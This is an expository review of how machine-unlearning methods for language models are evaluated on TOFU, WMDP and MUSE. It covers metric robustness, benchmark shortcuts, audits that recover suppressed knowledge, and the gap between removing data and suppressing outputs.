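By the end of 2024, researchers commonly cited a good score on TOFU or WMDP as evidence that an unlearning method works. *Position* (Thaker, Hu et al., 2024) reviewed 72 unlearning papers from that year and found that 31% used these two benchmarks. 82% of the papers tested forgetting and retention with separate sets of questions. The benchmarks' creators had advised caution, and the WMDP paper warns of "a false sense of model safety", but most of the papers that used the benchmarks cited the scores uncritically.

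Thaker and colleagues made small edits to the questions to see whether the scores would change. They excluded adversarial edits, so every question was ordinary English on the benchmark's subject.

### Questions that mix the two sets

Each TOFU question is about one author. Thaker and colleagues put two questions in one prompt, asking who was born in Astana on a certain date in 1952 and who was born in Accra on a certain date in 1953. The model should forget the first author, Nikolai Abilov, and remember the second, Adwoa Ampomah. A retrained model made something up about the first author and named the second correctly.

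The unlearned models generally treated both authors in the prompt alike. One model, trained on "I don't know" answers, refused the whole prompt. Another used ECO, a method that trains a separate classifier to recognise questions about the forget set and corrupts them before they reach the model. The classifier did not flag the double question, so the model received it uncorrupted and named both authors.

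Thaker and colleagues then compared ROUGE-L on retain questions asked alone and in pairs, when the models were meant to forget 10% of the authors. Scores fell sharply for refusal training and ECO, mostly because the models refused to answer either half. Scores barely changed for gradient ascent, although its F1 had been lower to begin with. A customer who asks in one message about the woman's bankruptcy and a neighbour's opening hours could therefore get both answers or neither.

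For WMDP, researchers changed the MMLU questions that measure retention by replacing a randomly chosen wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the biology forget text. They dropped questions containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT" because the new option might have been correct.

Zephyr-7B without unlearning generally did better on the altered questions, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. After RMU, its accuracy fell by about 28 percentage points across MMLU and nearly 30 in college biology, which left it close to chance. A variant of RMU with extra adversarial training did worse than chance in every category tested. The unlearning must be responsible, rather than the sensitivity to wording that is common in language models, because the same change helped the original model. RMU trains the model to scramble its activations on hazardous text, and a single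 term from that text may be enough to trigger this. The unlearned model's usual MMLU score of about 57% is therefore a poor guide to how well it answers harmless questions that happen to mention a virus.

### Passing with a filter

Nearly every question-answer pair in TOFU contains the author's full name. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that searches for the names of the forgotten authors and, if it finds one, replaces the model's output with an apology. The filter doesn't change the model, which still contains everything it learned about those authors. The filter blocked none of the retain questions. It blocked every forget question on the 1% and 5% splits and 99.7% of them on the 10% split, where it missed a pair that gave only a surname.

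This filter wouldn't score well on TOFU's forget quality, because it gives both right and wrong answers a probability of zero, which leaves the truth ratio undefined. But it would get excellent scores on metrics based on what the model writes. The filter would do much worse with real people, who share names and appear under nicknames and job titles.

ECO's score on WMDP had a stranger cause. Its developers had trained the classifier on the benchmark's questions instead of the forget text. The test program puts a line before each question that names its topic, and harmless topics often had names such as "college biology", while the hazardous ones never contained the word "college". The classifier had learned to look for that word. Without the line, it was right only 37% of the time, worse than a coin toss. (This applies to the first version of the ECO preprint.)

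Thaker and colleagues also trained a classifier on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. When placed in front of an unmodified Zephyr-7B, the classifier lowered biology accuracy to 31.7%, about the same as RMU's 31.2%, and left virology at 49.4%, compared with 25.9% for RMU. It was much weaker in cybersecurity, where accuracy was 39.8%, compared with 28.2% for RMU. When they trained it on WMDP's forget text instead, it could not tell the two kinds of question apart at all, so its success depended on having seen questions in the same format as the test.

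### Testing the metrics on models with known histories

A metric can also mislead even when the questions are sound. Dorna and colleagues built OpenUnlearning partly to find out which metrics are reliable. The software, released in March 2025, runs TOFU, MUSE and WMDP in one framework with nine unlearning methods and 16 metrics. Until then, RMU had existed only for WMDP, and NPO had different formulations for TOFU and MUSE. The shared framework also lets researchers compute MUSE's PrivLeak metric for a model that has unlearned TOFU's fictitious authors. Several of the developers had earlier helped to create TOFU or AltPO.

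The tests required models known either to have or to lack the facts in the forget set. They used Llama-3.2-1B and TOFU's 10% split. Thirty models were trained on the facts, in varied forms such as biographies and paraphrases, and another 30 on similar text without those facts. A metric's *faithfulness* is the AUC for telling the two groups apart, which is the chance that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than a randomly chosen model without it.

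To test *robustness*, Dorna and colleagues used eight methods to produce about 400 unlearned models. For each metric, they excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their utility and models that still scored as knowing the facts on that metric. They then ran two checks on the rest, which were models that a company might be tempted to release.

One check trains both the unlearned model and a retrained model on the forget set and compares how much their scores rise:

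$$R=\min\left(\frac{\text{rise in the retrained model's score}}{\text{rise in the unlearned model's score}},\,1\right)$$

If the retrained model goes from 0.1 to 0.4 and the unlearned one from 0.1 to 0.7, $R$ is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The unlearned model learned the facts twice as fast, so it probably still held some of them when its low score suggested it had forgotten them.

The other check stores the weights at lower precision, with four bits for each number. This adds no information about the authors, so the score shouldn't rise:

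$$Q=\min\left(\frac{\text{score before}}{\text{score after}},\,1\right)$$

(The labels in the preprint appear to turn this ratio upside down, which would reward a metric for jumping.) The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness, and robustness is itself the harmonic mean of $R$ and $Q$. These are the results for eight of the 12 metrics:

| Metric | Overall | Faithfulness | Lower precision ($Q$) | Relearning ($R$) |
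|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Exact memorization | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Truth ratio | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Probability of the original answer | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Membership inference, Min-K% | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
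| Membership inference, loss | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

*Extraction strength* measures how little of an answer a model must be given to reproduce the rest word for word. If it needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, the score is 0.75. *Exact memorization* is another name for Jang and colleagues' memorization accuracy.

Of the 12 metrics, the truth ratio was the best at distinguishing models that had seen the facts from models that hadn't, which supports TOFU's choice of it. But forget quality, the p-value that TOFU computes from the truth ratios, isn't among the 12, so the study didn't test its weaknesses. In about a fifth of the pairs, a model that had never seen the facts scored higher on ROUGE than one that had. Membership inference separated the two groups well but did badly on the precision check. Dorna and colleagues take this as a warning about MUSE's PrivLeak, which depends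 on membership inference, and cite an earlier study in which lower precision reversed a PrivLeak result.

A metric can score high on relearning robustness because it hardly responds to knowledge and so changes little when the model relearns. The probability of a paraphrase, for example, has almost perfect relearning robustness but the lowest faithfulness in the test. These results come from a single small model that learned the facts in fine-tuning, so the ranking of metrics may not hold for knowledge like WMDP's.

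### A ranking that depends on the average

Dorna and colleagues then compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU, with 27 tuning runs for each. They don't name the model or split for this comparison in the main text. The memorization score combines the four best metrics from the tests above, inverted so that higher means less knowledge. The privacy score combines four kinds of membership inference, and the utility score combines TOFU's model utility with the fluency of answers about forgotten authors.

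| Model | Utility | Privacy | Memorization | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Retrained | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| UNDIAL | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| AltPO | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| NPO | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
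| "I don't know" training with DPO | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Gradient difference | 0.79 | 0.003 | 0.97 | 0.009 |

SimNPO ranks first because it forgets roughly as much as retraining does and keeps its utility. RMU is only 0.01 behind overall but has much lower utility. NPO and AltPO rank low almost entirely because of their privacy scores of 0.06. Those scores are based on membership inference, which the same paper found to be the least robust kind of metric.

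The overall score is a harmonic mean. With an arithmetic mean, SimNPO would still lead at 0.65, but gradient difference would move from last to second with 0.59. Dorna and colleagues report that other ranking schemes give very different orders, and they leave the choice of a better scheme open.

A model can also score higher than the retrained model, which represents perfect unlearning. The retrained model gets only 0.58 overall because it gives fairly sensible answers about the authors it never read about, which lowers its memorization score. A method with 0.8 for memorization, 0.8 for privacy and 0.9 for utility would get 0.83 overall, even though its memorization score would be further from the retrained model's than SimNPO's is.

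### Facts from the original training

Facts about TOFU's fictional authors are easier to remove than most of what a model has learned. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) audited models that were supposed to have unlearned Harry Potter, TOFU's fictional authors or real celebrities. The celebrities come from RWKU, a benchmark of 200 famous people whom models learned about in their original training. The scores below are ROUGE recall on short factual questions. The last column gives the highest score from any of seven audits.

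| Model and method | Before unlearning | After | Highest in an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat, Harry Potter (Eldan and Russinovich's released model) | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3-8B, 30 celebrities, refusal training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3-8B, 30 celebrities, gradient ascent | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Llama-2-7B, TOFU 1%, gradient ascent | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Llama-2-7B, TOFU 5%, NPO | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

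An audit brought the score on the celebrities back to where it started, so refusal training had suppressed the answers and done little else. The Harry Potter model answered that the series had no headmaster of Hogwarts, but when asked who Albus Dumbledore was, it answered that he was the headmaster. The audits found hardly anything on the 5% split of TOFU. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the unlearning method had the exact text from which the model learned the facts, which a company rarely has when the facts are scattered across the web.

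The highest of seven scores is bound to overstate the audits' success somewhat. The Harry Potter test also had only 35 questions, chosen from those on which the original and unlearned models had differed, so it doesn't measure how much knowledge of the series remained overall. Phi-3-mini's scores on the celebrity questions are odder than the paper acknowledges. They rose from 0.63 before unlearning to between 0.70 and 0.77 after every one of the 12 unlearning runs. By this measure, Phi-3 hadn't forgotten anything that an audit could recover, though Chen and colleagues describe it as more resilient to auditing.

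More generally, as Dorna and colleagues point out, later tests have recovered much of the knowledge that models had supposedly unlearned.

### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Better metrics would not settle what a good score proves, because unlearning has two goals that can come apart. This is the argument of a position paper by researchers in machine learning, law and policy, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. (NeurIPS published it the next year with Cooper as first author, as Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*.)

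Removing data doesn't guarantee that the model stops producing the content. A company can delete every document with a certain phone number and retrain from scratch, and the new model may still generate that number because it has learned what phone numbers look like. In a more troubling example from Bogen and colleagues, a model has never seen one person's health records but has seen those of many similar people. A user who puts that person's address and background in the prompt may get a correct guess about an illness. Similarly, someone could tell a retrained model that the woman's house went to auction in 2009, ask what had probably happened, and get the answer "bankruptcy".

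Before retraining, somebody also has to decide what to leave out. To remove Spider-Man from an image model, a company could delete all the copyrighted pictures it can find, but photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes would remain. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders, and the colors red and blue would probably remove the character, but also a great deal that nobody wanted to remove. Bogen and colleagues therefore put "gold standard" in quotation marks when they write about retraining. The boundary is clear for TOFU because Maini and colleagues invented it, but two sensible people could draw the boundary for WMDP in quite different places and get different retrained models.

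A model may stop producing information that is still stored in its weights. Most tests of unlearning prompt the model and check its responses, and Bogen and colleagues give WMDP as an example. A low score is therefore evidence only of how the model responds to those prompts. If a law required a company to remove a particular training record, a method that only makes the record less likely to appear in the model's output would probably not comply.

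Copyright raises a further problem for scores such as ROUGE-L. In the United States, an output can infringe if it is "substantially similar" to a protected work, which courts judge case by case. According to Bogen and colleagues, no similarity measure lets a program decide this for every work. A low VerbMem score on MUSE can show that a model has stopped reciting a novel, but a court could still find that a scene the model writes in different words copies too much.

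Companies can reasonably reply that what the weights contain may matter little when customers can only send prompts to a company's servers and read the answers. Thaker and colleagues accept that, in this setting, it is fair to count methods that filter the questions or answers and leave the weights unchanged, and they say such filters may work better in practice than further training. Bogen and colleagues also allow that suppression may be enough in some cases, depending on the law and on whether exposing the information takes unusual, adversarial use.

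This reply is partly convincing in the case of the woman in the newspaper. Her main complaint is that the model repeats the story to anyone who types her name, and a reliable filter would stop that. But the company would have to run the filter for as long as it used the model, and keep the weights from leaking. The filter would also have to catch questions that identify her only by her street and the name of her shop. A company that releases its weights can't use this defence.

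The reply also changes what a benchmark should measure. A filter that refuses to discuss an author will never match a retrained model, which makes up an answer, and Thaker and colleagues consider it an open question which is better. To judge a filter, a benchmark would need to measure how often the filter misses questions in unfamiliar wording and how many harmless questions it blocks. TOFU is a poor test of either, because a search for names classifies its questions almost perfectly.

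### Scores in 2026

Recent papers often run the same methods on all three benchmarks. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, did this for a method called EUA, which tries to combine removal with refusal. It uses a quantity called *energy*, computed from the scores $z_v$ that the model gives to every possible next token (here with the temperature setting at 1):

$$E=-\log\sum_v e^{z_v}$$

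Three tokens with scores of 6, 3 and 0 give an energy of −6.05, and scores of 1, 0 and −1 give a higher energy of −1.41. Yang and colleagues interpret high energy as a sign that the model has no confident answer. Training raises the energy on the forget set and keeps it low on the retain set. When the model later gives a high-energy answer, a program replaces it with a refusal.

Energy is an imperfect measure of knowledge because lowering all of the model's output scores (logits) by 5 raises the energy by 5 without changing any probabilities. In principle, training could therefore meet the energy target on the forget set while leaving the old answer as the most probable one, hidden only by the refusal.

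The WMDP results below are for Zephyr-7B and the MUSE results for Llama-2-7B-chat on News. All the methods included a retain loss. SatImp is a variant of gradient ascent that weights each token separately. For reference, the last row gives the retrained model's scores from Lee and colleagues' preprint, whose target model scored within about a point of the target model used here.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | News VerbMem | News KnowMem | News utility |
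|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64.6% | 39.2% | 58.5% | 58.3 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| Gradient difference | 27.4% | 26.6% | 44.4% | 4.1 | 31.7 | 28.3 |
| NPO | 26.5% | 30.7% | 50.1% | 16.4 | 38.2 | 34.8 |
| SimNPO | 26.2% | 31.6% | 50.5% | 19.2 | 38.6 | 36.6 |
| RMU | 25.6% | 28.8% | 49.4% | 18.0 | 34.7 | 34.8 |
| SatImp | 25.5% | 29.6% | 51.5% | 21.0 | 30.0 | 35.2 |
| EUA | 25.7% | 27.4% | 52.6% | 1.8 | 0.8 | 39.1 |
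| Retrained | – | – | – | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |

On WMDP, every method now brings the biology score close to 25%, but the loss on MMLU ranges from about 6 points for EUA to 14 for gradient difference. In 2024, RMU left the same model with 31% in biology and 57% on MMLU. The newer runs unlearn more aggressively and lose more general knowledge, and their biology scores end up well below the 40% or so that O'Brien and colleagues measured in a model trained on filtered data.

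Yang and colleagues count lower memorization on MUSE as better, which puts EUA well ahead of the other methods on News. But its scores are about 19 points below the retrained model's on wording and 32 below on facts, and its refusals may account for some of that gap. RMU and SatImp come within about three points of the retrained model on both scores, but each reduces the model's utility by about a third. On Books, with ICLM-7B, EUA scores zero on both kinds of memorization and lowers utility from 67.0 to 50.5. Yang and colleagues' main tables include neither PrivLeak nor a retrained model.

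For TOFU, they combine existing metrics into scores for erasing, retention and writing quality, then take the root mean square of the three. On the 10% split with Llama-3.2-1B, EUA gets 8.3 and DPO gets 6.8, followed by SimNPO with 6.3, RMU with 6.1 and NPO with 5.3. A model that has unlearned nothing gets 5.2, more than gradient difference at 5.0. With a root mean square, good retention can make up for no forgetting at all, whereas the harmonic mean in Dorna and colleagues' ranking gave the untouched model zero. DPO, which seems to be the same refusal method that came second to last in that ranking, comes second here.

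Yang and colleagues also report that EUA, tested with Llama-3.1-8B, detects every question about the forgotten authors on this split. This is less impressive given that Thaker and colleagues got 99.7% by searching for names.

How carefully researchers tune a method can matter as much as which method they choose. *UnlearningSoup*, by some of the same researchers, averages the weights of the original model and two unlearned ones, and searches for the best proportions. On TOFU's 10% split with Llama-3.2-3B, this raised gradient difference from 5.6 to 7.8 on the paper's own combined score for erasing and retention. With the usual tuning, SimNPO scored 7.1 and LUNAR, a newer method that steers models toward refusals, scored 7.4. The text produced about the forgotten authors after gradient difference was still very poor, scoring 2.2 for language quality against LUNAR's 7.4. The search chooses the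 proportions by measuring extraction strength on the forget and retain data, which is also part of the final score, so some of the gain may come from optimizing for the test.

The paper's results for BS-T, another recent method, are the best sign of progress on MUSE. *UnlearningSoup* combines VerbMem and KnowMem into one score, their root mean square. On News, that score would be 27.6 for Lee and colleagues' retrained model. BS-T gets 24.8 with a utility of 43.9, and averaging the weights brings these to 21.3 and 48.7. NPO with a KL penalty, one of the better methods in the 2024 preprint, works out at 39.5 with a utility of 45.4. The averaged model is therefore closer than NPO to the retrained model on memorization, and it keeps more of the knowledge it should. However, a combined score can hide whether a model has lost the wording but kept the facts. The table also has no PrivLeak column,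 so it doesn't show whether someone could still tell which articles the model had unlearned.
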